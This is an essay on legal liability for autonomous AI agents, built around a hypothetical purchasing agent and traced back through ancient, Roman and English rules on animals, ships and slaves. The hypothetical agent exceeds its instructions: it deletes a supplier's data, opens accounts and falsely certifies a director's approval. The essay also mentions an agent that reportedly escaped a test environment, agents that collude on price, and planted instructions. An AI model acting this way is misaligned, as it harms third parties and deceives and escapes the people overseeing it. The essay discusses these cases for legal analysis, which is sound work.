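# Can the Law Keep Treating Autonomous AI Agents as Tools?

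## What does it mean to treat an AI agent as a tool?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software or machines, with little human direction. The law currently treats such a system as a thing, with no property or obligations of its own. When it causes damage, courts look for a human or company to hold responsible. Lawyers often call it a tool, like a spreadsheet or a forklift. That label was easy to accept when software did only what a programmer had specified, but AI agents choose many of their own steps, and lawyers disagree about how far the label applies to them.

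Suppose a manufacturer (the deployer) uses an AI agent built by another company (the developer) in its purchasing department. A manager tells the agent to keep the plant stocked with bolts and save money where possible, then turns to other work. Over the next two days, the agent orders forty thousand bolts with the wrong thread. It uses its log-in details for a supplier's ordering portal to clear up what look like duplicate records, and deletes the supplier's customer data in the process. It also opens trade accounts with three new vendors to get new-customer discounts, and on each form it ticks a box confirming that a director has approved the application, though none has. Nobody had told the agent to do any of this or forbidden it.

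### Persons, things and the people who answer for them

Western legal systems divide the world into persons and things. In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) describe persons as the subjects of rights, able to bear duties and appear in court, and things as the objects over which persons hold rights. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or bear duties, so a limited company qualifies even though it has no mind. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, follows the legal theorist Visa Kurki in describing personhood as a bundle of separate positions (rights, duties, capacities to act, liability) that lawmakers can assign in different combinations. Saying that an AI agent is not a person therefore means that lawmakers have assigned it none of these positions, regardless of how intelligent it is or whether it feels anything.

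Legal systems have so far mostly declined to treat AI as a legal person. Ning and Ding report that Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not one. Brensing lists the jurisdictions, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, that refused to accept an AI system called DABUS as the inventor on a patent application. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on non-deliberate harm drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is the fullest recent treatment in England. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the final version in July 2026. The statement does not bind the courts. It starts from the position that AI has no legal personality in English law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted of the draft.

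When a thing causes someone a loss, the usual claim is negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm of a reasonably foreseeable kind. The supplier in the purchasing case might argue that the manufacturer was careless to let the agent work unsupervised on somebody else's portal with the power to delete records. This argument does not require the agent to have done wrong, because it treats the agent only as the means by which the manufacturer's carelessness caused harm, as a badly loaded lorry might be.

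Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Product liability is the familiar example. Since the 1980s, producers in Britain and elsewhere in Europe have had to pay for harm caused by their defective products, and the injured person can sometimes sue the importer or supplier instead. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms, explained in *AI and the Law* (2025) that this is partly meant to put responsibility on those in a supply chain best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. In the purchasing case, that reasoning favours holding the developer liable rather than the manufacturer.

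The law has different rules for people who act on behalf of others. A legal agent is a person authorised to act for another, the principal, and contracts the legal agent makes within that authority bind the principal. Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong even when one is not at fault, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. If a human purchasing clerk had carelessly wiped the supplier's data in the course of the job, the supplier could have sued the manufacturer without showing that any manager was at fault.

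If an AI agent replaces the clerk, the supplier can no longer make that claim. An AI tool is not a person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does, as Slaughter and May explain in *New statement on liability for AI harms*. Vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable in the first place, as Mishcon de Reya add in *AI and liability* (2026). The manufacturer would still be liable for a manager who set up the agent carelessly, since the manager is an employee, but the supplier would have to find and prove that carelessness, which makes it harder to claim for the same loss.

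### Three claims inside one word

Calling an AI agent a tool can mean up to three things: that the agent is not a legal person, that some human or company is always responsible for what it does, and that its own choices never change who is responsible or for how much. Someone can accept some of these claims without the others. From here on, "tool status" means only the first two claims, and "strict tool status" means all three.

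Even if somebody always "answers" for a tool, nobody may be liable for the harm it causes. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Its makers had designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, and it had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. They could argue that the injury was unforeseeable. The Commission sees a difficulty with that defence, because even a very small risk can count as foreseeable, and it is enough to foresee that a robot sharing a floor with a baby might well hurt it somehow, without foreseeing exactly how. But if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they may have breached no duty, and then the family cannot recover damages in negligence. The Commission calls cases in which no person is liable "liability gaps", and points out that they are not peculiar to AI, since nobody is liable for much of the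 harm that humans cause either.

Treating an AI agent as a tool means only that the law counts the agent's acts as the acts of some human or company, a step lawyers call attribution. A defendant can still argue that proper care was taken, but not that the machine should be sued instead.

Suppose a legislature made the deployer pay for losses an agent causes while carrying out its assigned task, and the developer pay for losses it causes while pursuing a project of its own. The manufacturer would bear the loss on the bolts. The developer would probably owe the supplier for the deleted data, since no one had asked the agent to clean up another company's records. The agent would still own nothing and owe nothing, and a company would answer for each of its acts. But which company was liable would depend on what the agent had chosen to do, so a court would have to examine that choice, much as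 it now asks whether an employee was doing the job or running a private errand. The rule would therefore preserve tool status but not strict tool status. Roman law did something similar when it classed slaves as property but let the extent of a master's liability vary with what the slave had done and what the master knew of it.

English law may be moving in this direction. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce thinks that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes in autonomous mode. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the Taskforce also thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. The two views are compatible if the first is mainly about whoever built the purchasing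 agent as a product and the second about the laboratory whose language model runs inside it.

A defender of strict tool status can reasonably reply that autonomy is a design feature, like a car's lack of a steering wheel, and that a court can hold the developer to account for the design without asking what the agent "chose". Courts can assess foreseeability the same way, as they do for boilers and floods. This reply works as long as judges can treat the agent's behaviour as an event like any other. It fails when the outcome depends on whether the agent was still pursuing its assigned task, a question that doesn't arise with a boiler. The Law Commission mentions a riskier possibility, in which a defendant argues that an AI system's unpredicted output was an "intervening cause" that broke the chain between the defendant's conduct and the harm. If a court accepted that argument and there was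 no one else to sue, the agent's choice would leave the victim without a defendant, which would damage ordinary tool status too.

### What it would take for the arrangement to last

A legal arrangement is stable if it can last without leaving victims uncompensated, contradicting itself, rewarding evasion or needing more and more exceptions. An arrangement can meet some of these conditions and fail others.

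To be paid, the supplier must find a liable defendant who has money. A defendant who is too poor or too hard to find is judgment-proof. AI supply chains make the search for a liable defendant longer. The Law Commission lists separate stages for gathering data, training the model, building software around it, adapting it to a task, testing, deployment and monitoring. Each stage may involve a different company, several countries may be involved, and the Commission considers each company's duties unclear at present. This uncertainty also makes insurance harder to get. The Commission warns that without insurance, people may go without help or need it at public expense.

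Consistency means that if the law attributes an act to the manufacturer for one purpose, it should not treat that act as the machine's own for another without a good reason. If a manufacturer can enforce the contracts its agent makes, it should not be able to deny responsibility for the accounts its agent opens. American slave law was notoriously inconsistent in this way, because courts treated the same human being as property in a sale and as a responsible person in a criminal trial.

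The Law Commission describes two competing firms whose AI agents collude on price without the firms' knowledge. If ignorance is a complete defence, each firm keeps the profit and has an incentive not to check what its agent is doing. Ning and Ding cite an objection by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that granting AI personhood would allow "responsibility laundering", with people using autonomous proxies to avoid responsibility. The objection also applies to a badly designed version of tool status, because a firm could avoid liability by not knowing what its agent did.

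Exceptions are harder to judge because every body of law has some, but a growing number of them is a warning sign. If lawmakers need separate rules for vehicles, trading systems and purchasing software, each written because the general rule produced an indefensible result, the general rule will eventually govern very few cases.

The tests can also conflict. Making deployers pay for everything would please the supplier, but it would tempt manufacturers to run their AI agents through subsidiaries with no money.

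Opinion on the present state of English law is somewhat divided. The Taskforce's view is that contract, negligence, product liability and other established doctrines already give victims remedies, according to *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) by SCL, a technology law society. Its statement also left areas of uncertainty that call for government action, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain*. The statement deals only with non-deliberate harm in private law, so it is mainly evidence about whether victims get compensated, and much weaker evidence about crimes and other rules that depend on intention. Brensing is more pessimistic. He argues that as AI systems pursue goals more independently, the responsibility of developers and owners becomes "formal", detached from any real power over the decision. This fairly describes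 the manager with the bolts, but it is not yet an argument against making the manufacturer pay, because strict liability has never depended on control over the particular decision.

### How far an instruction now reaches

The more AI agents do unsupervised, the harder it is to treat them as tools. The usual measure of how much they can do is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, most often half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) found that the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025. By November 2026, public models were reaching up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a human expert, on a new and harder set of tasks,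 and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The time horizon measures human working time rather than how long the software runs, and at the horizon half the attempts fail. The exact values are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error in those timings could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

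A bigger reason for caution in the purchasing case is that the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also had models design new AI evaluations, which takes judgment, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Results on real work are mixed too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished, without human help, 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegated to them. Deciding whether to tidy up a supplier's records, unlike checking a thread size, takes judgment, and AI agents are now capable enough to get a long way into a job before they face such a question.

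The length of a job matters legally because of how an AI agent works through it. The agent breaks the goal into steps, acts on the first, looks at the result and picks the next. The manager sets the goal and perhaps a budget. The agent decides everything else, and it bases each later choice on results the manager never saw. Suppose, for illustration, that the manager would have approved any single step with a probability of 99 per cent, and that the steps are independent. The chance that every step is acceptable is 0.99 raised to the number of steps, which is about 90 per cent for ten steps and about 37 per cent for a hundred. On a long enough job, the agent will therefore probably do something nobody wanted, though it remains hard to predict what.

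In the same month as the Taskforce's statement, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped a controlled test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without direct human instruction. *AI liability enters the real world*, by Penningtons, discusses the incident alongside the statement.

Human clerks given open-ended instructions have always done things their employers didn't expect. Vicarious liability can cover such acts because an employer is liable for an employee's wrong if it was closely enough connected with the job, whether or not the employer's instruction led to it. A tool is not an employee and cannot commit a wrong for which its user would be liable. Unless a strict liability rule applies, the supplier's claim therefore has to rest on something a person did or failed to do, such as granting the agent deletion rights or failing to check on it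 the first evening. The longer the agent can work alone, the more of its own choices lie between that person's conduct and the lost data.

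## How did the law deal with animals and objects that caused harm?

For nearly four thousand years, legal systems have dealt with property that causes harm without anyone telling it to, such as an ox that wanders down a street and kills somebody, or a ship that sinks another ship while its owner is at home in a different country. Courts treated both as things, and no legislature gave either rights, so the rules about them are early forms of tool status. Many of these rules departed from strict tool status, however, because who paid could depend on what an animal did and why.

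### Oxen that had gored before

The oldest rules come from two Mesopotamian kingdoms of about the eighteenth century BC, Eshnunna and Hammurabi's Babylon. Under Hammurabi's code, the family of a person killed by an ox got nothing if the animal had shown no earlier sign of danger. The case "has no remedy", in Johns's translation, *The Oldest Code of Laws in the World*. If the ox had already shown it was dangerous and the owner had neither blunted its horns nor penned it in, he owed half a mina of silver (30 shekels) for a man of good birth and a third of a mina (20 shekels) for a slave. At the wages set in the code, a labourer who worked every day would have earned about 11 shekels a year, so 30 shekels was close to three years' pay.

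The biblical version, in Exodus 21, is harsher. In the translation at Open Bible Data, the community must stone an ox that kills a man or woman, and nobody may eat its flesh, but the owner goes free. If the ox was in the habit of goring, and the owner had been warned and still failed to keep it in, he too must die unless he pays whatever ransom is demanded. St. Mary's University's *The Goring Ox* converts the penalties in all three codes into shekels, which makes them easier to compare:

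| | No warning to the owner | Warning ignored, free victim | Warning ignored, enslaved victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eshnunna | No rule survives | 40 shekels | 15 shekels |
| Hammurabi | No claim | 30 shekels | 20 shekels |
| Exodus | Ox stoned, owner free | Ox stoned, owner executed or ransomed | Ox stoned, 30 shekels |

The Exodus verse about slaves doesn't repeat the condition that the owner had been warned, so placing its 30 shekels in the last column is an interpretation.

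The codes also differ on what counts as a warning. In Johns's version of Hammurabi, the ox has shown its vice by pushing people, which suggests that its past behaviour might be enough. In another translation, reproduced by the Jewish educational organisation Torah in Motion, other people have told the owner about it. In Eshnunna, the authorities of the city ward had to notify him. If only actual knowledge counts, an owner benefits from not finding out how his ox behaves. An official notice removes that advantage and gives the victim's family something specific to prove.

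When one ox killed another, how the owners shared the loss depended on whether the attacking ox was known to gore. The laws of Eshnunna and Exodus both required the owners to split the price of the live ox and the carcass equally. Torah in Motion gives a rabbinic example in which each ox was worth 200 dinars and the carcass 50, so each owner received 125 and lost 75. But if the ox was known to gore and its owner had not kept it in, Exodus required him to give "ox for ox" and take the carcass, so he bore the whole loss of 150. The equal split is only fair when the oxen are of similar value. If an ox worth 40 killed one worth 200 and left a carcass worth 20, each owner would receive 30, so the owner of the more valuable ox would lose 170 and the other only 10.

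The three codes were probably related, so the idea they share doesn't show that any society with oxen would arrive at it. *The Goring Ox in Near Eastern Laws* (1966) argues that the codes were linked. Wright goes further in *How Exodus Revises the Laws of Hammurabi*, arguing that whoever wrote the Exodus laws knew Hammurabi's and was revising them.

Only Exodus requires the ox to die, by stoning. Many scholars have read this as the execution of a murderer. Jackson (1974), in *The Goring Ox Again*, points out that the victim's family was responsible for killing a murderer and would normally have used a sword, and that the biblical laws on homicide never call for stoning. In the early narratives, crowds stone people without a trial to protect themselves. Exodus also orders the stoning or shooting of any person or animal that touches Mount Sinai, so that nobody has to touch the offender. Jackson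 thinks a semi-nomadic group might even have been content to drive the ox into the desert. Jackson's account explains the choice of stoning well but is weaker on why a settled people kept the rule, and he accepts that later readers gave it penal and religious meanings.

### Why the animal did it

Rome's first written code, the Twelve Tables of about 451 BC, let someone harmed by a four-footed animal sue its owner. However careful he had been, the owner had to pay for the damage or hand over the animal. Roman masters had the same choice when their slaves committed wrongs. The jurist Ulpian described the action against animal owners, the *actio de pauperie*, in the early third century AD, in a passage translated in *The Digest or Pandects* (Scott, 1932).

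Ulpian wrote that an animal cannot commit a legal wrong because it has no reason. He and other Roman jurists still considered why it had acted. The owner was liable if a horse kicked someone who was stroking it, but if it kicked because somebody had hurt it, the victim had to sue that person. A driver who overloaded a mule was liable for harm caused by the load it threw off. If a dog broke away from the person leading it, that person was liable if someone else could have held it more securely. Quintus Mucius, an earlier jurist, gave the owner of a ram killed in a fight with another ram no claim if the dead ram had started the fight.

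Klausberger (2025), in *Actio de Pauperie*, explains these decisions by the risk the owner had to bear, which was that a tame animal might suddenly turn wild despite its training. If another person's carelessness or provocation explained what the animal did, the harm had not come from this risk, and the action failed. Other scholars think the jurists were looking for something like fault in the animal. Klausberger's reading fits better with Ulpian's remark about reason. It also means that Roman courts could examine an animal's behaviour closely without treating it as a person. In the purchasing case, a modern court could similarly ask whether the AI agent deleted the supplier's data unprompted or because someone had planted a false instruction in the portal.

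An owner could always hand over the animal instead of paying for the damage, so he never had to lose more than the animal was worth. If a mule worth 500 sesterces did 2,000 sesterces' worth of damage, the owner could give up the mule, and the victim would still be 1,500 short. Klausberger concludes that on this point Roman law put the owner's interests above the victim's.

The victim had to sue whoever owned the animal at the time of the claim, even if someone else had owned it when it did the damage. This meant he didn't have to trace former owners, but it also meant he lost his claim if the animal died before the parties had formally defined the issue for trial. An owner who falsely denied in court that the animal was his lost the right to surrender it and owed the full amount.

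The rule worked worst for the most dangerous animals. A captive bear that escaped belonged to nobody, so there was no owner to sue. A separate edict of the aediles, the magistrates in charge of Rome's streets and markets, made people liable for dogs and dangerous wild animals they kept where others commonly passed. The keeper was liable whether or not he owned the animal, and he had no right to surrender it. In the version quoted in *The Goring Ox in Near Eastern Laws*, he owed 200 gold coins for the death of a free person and double the loss for damage to property. Klausberger notes that the keeper was the person best able to control the risk, and that many keepers made money from wild animals in public shows.

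### Dangerous kinds and known vices

English law also once allowed surrender. In *Early Forms of Liability*, the first lecture of *The Common Law*, Holmes (1881) cites a statement from 1333 that a man whose dog had killed another man's sheep could end the matter by promptly offering the dog to the sheep's owner. He also cites a judge's 1676 statement that the former keeper of a tame fox was not liable once it had escaped and gone wild, the same rule that Roman law applied to the bear.

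By the nineteenth century, courts held anyone who kept a dangerous kind of animal, such as a lion, strictly liable for the injuries it caused. Anyone who kept a tame kind was strictly liable only if he knew that this particular animal tended to do that sort of harm. Lawyers call this knowledge *scienter*, Latin for "knowingly". In *May v Burdett* (1846), a monkey bit a woman, and its owner objected that she had not accused him of carelessness. The court held that she did not need to, because he had kept the monkey knowing that it bit people.

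If an animal belonged to a dangerous species, its own temperament did not affect liability. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog barked at a trained elephant, which chased it and knocked a booth onto a woman. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but still held the circus liable. Ulpian would have held the dog's owner liable, because in his view, when one animal provoked another, the claim concerned the provoking animal.

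Parliament replaced these rules for England and Wales with the Animals Act 1971. Under the Act, a species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they cause is likely to be severe. The keeper of such an animal is liable without proof of fault or knowledge. For any other animal, the claimant must show that the damage was of a kind the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or was likely to be severe if the animal caused it. That likelihood must come from a characteristic that the species does not normally have, or has only at particular times or in particular circumstances, and the keeper must have known about it. The Act also covers the escaped fox, because a keeper who loses an animal remains its keeper until somebody else takes it on.

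The words "in particular circumstances" have been difficult to apply. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened a group of horses, which broke out of a properly fenced field and ran onto a dual carriageway, where one collided with a car. The House of Lords held the keepers liable by three votes to two. Horses do not normally bolt like this, but they do when they panic, and the keepers knew that. On this reading, a keeper can be strictly liable for behaviour that is normal for a frightened horse, and little more than a general familiarity with horses meets the knowledge requirement. A similar rule for AI agents would raise the same difficulty. The manufacturer in the purchasing case might have known only that agents in general sometimes go beyond their instructions, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough to make it liable.

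### Things forfeited for causing death

Under an old rule that lasted in English law until 1846, the owner of an animal or object that caused a fatal accident had to forfeit it or pay its value to the Crown. A coroner's jury identified the animal or object and set its value. It was called a *deodand*, from the Latin for something to be given to God, and the Crown was supposed to spend the money for the good of the dead person's soul. Many local lords had acquired the Crown's right to collect.

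An owner's innocence did not prevent forfeiture. Holmes quotes a book of about 1530 in which a man kills someone with another man's sword, and the owner loses the sword although "no default is in the owner". A horse that had killed someone remained forfeit even if its owner sold it before the victim died. Because the weapon was forfeit, an indictment for homicide had to state what it was and its value, such as a penknife worth sixpence, until well into the nineteenth century.

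How much the owner lost depended partly on whether the object had been moving. William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries* (1765) that if a man fell to his death while climbing the wheel of a standing cart, only the wheel was forfeit. If the cart ran him over, the owner lost the cart and its load, because their weight had made the injury worse. Blackstone also wrote that juries often avoided a harsh result by blaming only a minor part of the object, and that the Court of King's Bench generally refused to help lords who complained.

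In the railway age, juries began to use the same freedom to make large awards instead. On Christmas Eve 1841, a Great Western train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting, near Reading, and nine third-class passengers died. The inquest jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and wagons. Other juries around 1840 also made large awards against railway and steamboat companies, apparently because they thought the companies deserved punishment. The companies challenged the awards, and judges quashed some of them for defects in the coroner's paperwork. Even when an award survived, the company owed the money to the Crown, not to the bereaved. The bereaved couldn't sue for compensation either, because the courts had held since *Baker v Bolton* (1808) that causing a person's death gave nobody else a civil claim.

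Parliament passed two Acts in August 1846. One abolished deodands. The other, the Fatal Accidents Act, let close relatives sue if the dead person could have sued had he lived. The money now went to the people who had suffered the loss. But the relatives had to prove a wrongful act or neglect, which no jury had needed to find for a deodand, so the companies no longer owed anything for a death that was nobody's fault.

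Courts in continental Europe sometimes put the animal itself on trial. In 1457 a court at Savigny, in Burgundy, sentenced a sow to hang for killing a five-year-old boy, but spared her six piglets because nobody could prove that they had joined in. Church courts ordered rats and insects to leave the fields, sometimes after hearing an advocate for the animals. Historians disagree about the purpose of these proceedings. One old explanation is that people thought animals could be guilty. Jackson notes that some punishments of animals rested instead on the belief that a demon had possessed them. The economist Peter Leeson argues that the Church used its trials of vermin to strengthen belief in its powers, which helped it collect tithes. His theory fits the rats better than the sow, which a secular court tried. The Savigny court weighed the evidence against each animal, but we can't tell from this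 whether the judges thought a pig could deserve punishment.

### Ships as defendants

A ship could be a deodand too, if someone fell from it and drowned in fresh water. If the death happened at sea, according to Holmes, the admiral claimed the ship in his own court. Admiralty courts also let private claimants sue a ship by name, have it arrested in port and collect what they were owed from its sale. Lawyers call this an action *in rem*, meaning against a thing.

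The US Supreme Court applied this idea to ships whose owners had done nothing wrong. In *The Malek Adhel* (1844), the captain of a brig had attacked several other vessels without the owners' knowledge. The Court held that the owners had lost the ship, but it gave them back the cargo. In *The China* (1868), New York law had required a British steamship to take a local pilot, whose mistake sank another vessel. The Court held the ship liable even though the owners had not chosen the pilot.

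Holmes compared such cases to a stable keeper hiring out a horse and wagon to a careless driver. If the driver runs someone down, nobody thinks the victim can seize the wagon. He concluded that the maritime rules only made sense if judges had been treating the ship as a person. He saw a practical advantage in the rules, since a foreign owner may be out of reach while his ship is in the harbour, but he thought this had merely helped an older way of thinking survive. In *The Malek Adhel*, Justice Joseph Story gave the practical reason more weight than Holmes did. He called the ship the offender, but he also wrote that treating it this way was necessary, as the only adequate way to suppress such wrongs or secure payment for the victims.

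In *The Indian Grace (No 2)* (1998), the House of Lords dropped the fiction and treated the owners as the real defendants in a claim against a ship. The action is still useful because the claimant can arrest the ship. Seizing an AI agent would be little help. The supplier in the purchasing case could seize a copy of the software, but the manufacturer could run another copy the same afternoon, and the supplier might not be able to sell the seized one.

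The law also limited what a shipowner could lose. Under an 1851 Act of Congress, an owner could give up the ship and the money it was due to earn on the voyage, and owe nothing more. The result resembles the Roman surrender of a mule, although the stated reason was commercial. According to Holmes, the legislators thought a merchant who puts part of his property into a risky venture should lose no more than that part, which is also the principle behind the limited company. But the limit did not apply if the loss had happened with the owner's "privity or knowledge", so how much he had to pay again depended on what he knew.

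American courts valued the ship after the disaster, which could leave almost nothing to pay claims. When the *Titanic* sank in 1912, killing about 1,500 people, all that remained was some lifeboats and the fares and freight money, worth less than $100,000 in total. Two years later the Supreme Court allowed the British owners to invoke the American limit, in an opinion by Holmes, who was by then a justice. Congress changed the rule for deaths and injuries in 1935, after a fire on the liner *Morro Castle* had killed more than 130 people. If the remains of the ship were worth too little, the owner now had to add money in proportion to its tonnage. English statutes had used fixed sums per ton since the nineteenth century.

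### From the thing to its owner

Holmes thought that all these rules began with a desire for revenge on the thing that had caused the harm, which the owner had to give up. An owner who wanted to keep it could pay instead, and in time payment became the normal outcome. Later lawyers, he argued, forgot why owners had been made to surrender things and supplied their own reasons, such as that the owner must have been careless or that it would be unjust for him to lose more than the thing was worth. They then changed the rules to fit these reasons.

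Holmes's best evidence is the Roman rule that the claim followed the animal to a new owner. If liability had been based on the owner's carelessness, the victim would have sued whoever controlled the animal when it did the damage. Holmes also thought the owner originally owed nothing except the animal, so surrendering it looks like a cap on liability only if we assume that the owner owed full damages in the first place.

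Klausberger agrees that surrender probably began as a means of revenge and only later became a cap on the owner's liability. But he finds no direct evidence that the early Romans held animals themselves liable. If Jackson is right, the ox in Exodus isn't an example of vengeance either.

Holmes quoted the verse about an ox whose owner had no warning, but left out the next one, in which a warning makes the owner liable. The Babylonian laws are a more serious problem for his account, though he could not have known Hammurabi's code, which archaeologists found twenty years after he wrote. The code is more than a thousand years older than the Twelve Tables, yet it makes the careless owner pay in silver and does not require anyone to surrender or kill the ox. Klausberger calls it astonishing that these older laws depend more on fault than the Roman one did. Holmes may well be right about Rome and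 the early Germanic laws, where he found a similar movement from surrender to payment, but as a general history of liability his account has the order wrong in at least one major case. His evidence on ships was also thin in places, and he admitted that he could not find a fifteenth-century authority that a later lawyer had cited for suing the ship alone.

His more general point, that a rule can outlive its original reason and acquire a new one, is easier to accept. The juries that fined railway companies used a medieval religious forfeiture for their own purpose. But the later reforms had little to do with forgotten vengeance. Parliament acted in 1846, when railway deaths were leading to large awards but no money for widows, and Congress acted in 1935, when burnt-out ships were worth too little to pay the victims.

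Limiting liability to the value of the animal or object caused much of this trouble, and the same limit would suit AI agents badly. The agent in the purchasing case might cost a few pounds to run but destroy records worth millions, so a manufacturer that could settle the claim by handing over the agent would pay almost nothing. The rule about known vices would carry over more easily. A manufacturer that kept using an agent after it had deleted another company's data would be in much the same position as the owner of an ox that had gored before.

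## How did Roman law make masters answer for slaves?

If a Roman's mule or slave caused damage, he could hand over the mule or slave instead of paying, because in law he owned both. But slaves also borrowed money, ran shops, commanded ships and sometimes cheated customers. The old rules on harm didn't help a supplier collect an unpaid bill, so Roman magistrates added a separate set of claims for contracts. The slave remained property under both sets of rules, but how much the master owed could depend on what he had authorised, what he knew and what the slave had chosen to do.

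### Property that did business

According to Buckland in *The Slave as Man*, a chapter of a treatise first published in 1908, slaves handled most of Rome's commerce by the time of the classical jurists, roughly the first three centuries AD. Farm labourers and coachmen took no part, but other slaves held positions of trust. Many examples survive in the Digest, a collection of extracts from the jurists that the emperor Justinian issued in AD 533. In Scott's translation, one slave keeps a moneylender's table, another takes advance payments for a baker's bread, and a third manages an oil business in Arles, with authority to borrow for it.

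A slave could own nothing, and nobody could sue him. Whatever he acquired belonged to his master, including the right to enforce a bargain the slave had made. Ulpian wrote that, strictly speaking, a slave could neither owe nor be owed anything, and that people who spoke of a slave's debts were describing a fact, not a legal obligation. Deibel (2021) explains in *Back to (for) the Future* that the jurists still called such debts "natural obligations", which no court would enforce, though anyone who paid one could not demand the money back.

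Under this arrangement, a master could sue for the price if his slave sold wine on credit, but if the slave bought wine on credit, the seller could sue nobody. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, say that traders became reluctant to deal with other people's slaves. The problem grew after the second century BC, when conquest had filled Roman households with slaves and masters were leaving more of their business to them. The praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, gradually gave creditors new claims against the master, whom victims of a slave's wrongs could already sue.

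### Pay, or hand over the slave

Lawyers call the master's choice between paying for a slave's wrong and surrendering the slave "noxal liability". Gaius explains in the *Fourth Commentary* of his textbook, written around AD 160, that it would be unjust for a master to lose more than the slave himself because of the slave's misconduct. The rule applied to theft under the Twelve Tables, to damage to property under a later statute called the *lex Aquilia*, and to insult and robbery under the praetor's edict. Holmes and Buckland both thought noxal liability had begun as private vengeance.

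As with animals, the claim followed the slave to a new owner. If the master freed him, the victim could sue the former slave directly, and nobody could surrender him any more. If a free man did wrong and later became a slave, his new master had to pay or surrender him. A master had no claim against his own slave, because the jurists thought no obligation could exist between them. They disagreed about a victim who later bought the slave who had wronged him. Gaius's school held that the claim ended permanently, while the rival school thought it revived once the victim no longer owned the slave.

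A master was liable only if the slave was "in his power", which Ulpian took to mean that the master could actually produce him. Runaways and slaves who were abroad did not count, so a slave who escaped could leave his victim with no one to sue. To stop masters from arranging such escapes, the praetor let the victim demand that the master swear that the slave was not in his power and that he had not brought this about by fraud. A master who refused to swear lost the case. If several people had claims, the first to win judgment got the slave, and the praetor refused to enforce the later judgments.

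These rules applied only if the master had not known what the slave was doing. If he had known and could have prevented it, he owed the full amount and could not surrender the slave instead. The jurist Paul, also in Scott's translation, says that a master who sees his slave doing harm across a river but cannot stop him does not "know" in the relevant sense. A master who did know stayed liable even if he later sold or freed the slave, or the slave died. If two people owned a slave and only one had known, the victim could sue that one for the full amount, while the other could still surrender the slave.

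In *The limits of culpa levissima* (2008), Tellegen-Couperus discusses when a master was liable for a slave's wrong. A master who had ordered it was liable as if he had done it himself, and one who knew nothing could surrender the slave. The harder case was the master who knew and did nothing, and Ulpian treated him like the master who gave the order. Gimenez-Candela has argued that this rule originally covered only damage under the *lex Aquilia*, and that Justinian's compilers altered the texts to extend it to other wrongs. Tellegen-Couperus rejects this argument because it depends on a distinction between two kinds of knowledge that appears nowhere in the sources. Both scholars agree that the rule applied to property damage.

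### Six claims on a slave's contract

Creditors had six claims against the master. Three made him liable for the whole debt, and the other three set a limit.

The simplest case was a deal the master had ordered (*quod iussu*). The master owed the whole price because, as Gaius put it, anyone who makes such a deal is relying on the master, not the slave. The order could be general, as in Ulpian's example of a master who tells a trader, "Transact what business you desire with my slave Stichus, at my risk." A master could withdraw his authority before the deal was made. If he approved a deal afterwards, he was bound as though he had ordered it.

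A master who put a slave in charge of a shop or other business was also liable in full for the contracts the slave made in running it (*actio institoria*), because someone who profits from a manager's contracts ought to be bound by them. The contract had to fall within the slave's job, so a slave appointed only to buy did not bind his master by selling. A master could avoid liability by putting up a notice telling customers not to deal with the slave. Ulpian said it should be in plain letters, conspicuously placed in front of the shop, and in Greek or Latin, whichever suited the neighbourhood. The master was still liable if rain washed the notice away, or if the slave took it down to deceive a customer who had no part in the trick.

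Outsiders could not always tell what business a slave had been appointed to do. Titianus Primus had appointed a slave to lend money and take security for it. The slave also took on the debts of people who dealt in barley, and then ran away. When a creditor sued, Titianus said he had never appointed the slave for that kind of business. The official responsible for Rome's food supply decided against him, because the slave had also been renting granaries and paying many people. Paul, who reports the case, told the emperor that masters were not usually liable for such guarantees, but the emperor upheld the decision because Titianus seemed to have let the slave act for him in all these matters.

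The rule for ships (*actio exercitoria*) was stricter. Someone selling rope to a captain in a distant port often had no time to find out who he was, or even whether he was free. The ship's operator was therefore liable in full for the contracts of the captain and of any substitute captain, even one he had expressly forbidden the captain to appoint. But the operator was not bound if he had authorised cargoes of vegetables or hemp and the captain took on marble. Someone who lent money for repairs didn't have to prove that the captain had spent it on them, but did have to check that the ship needed repairs and that the sum was reasonable. The jurist Africanus also faults a lender who advances money for a sail on an island where nobody could buy one.

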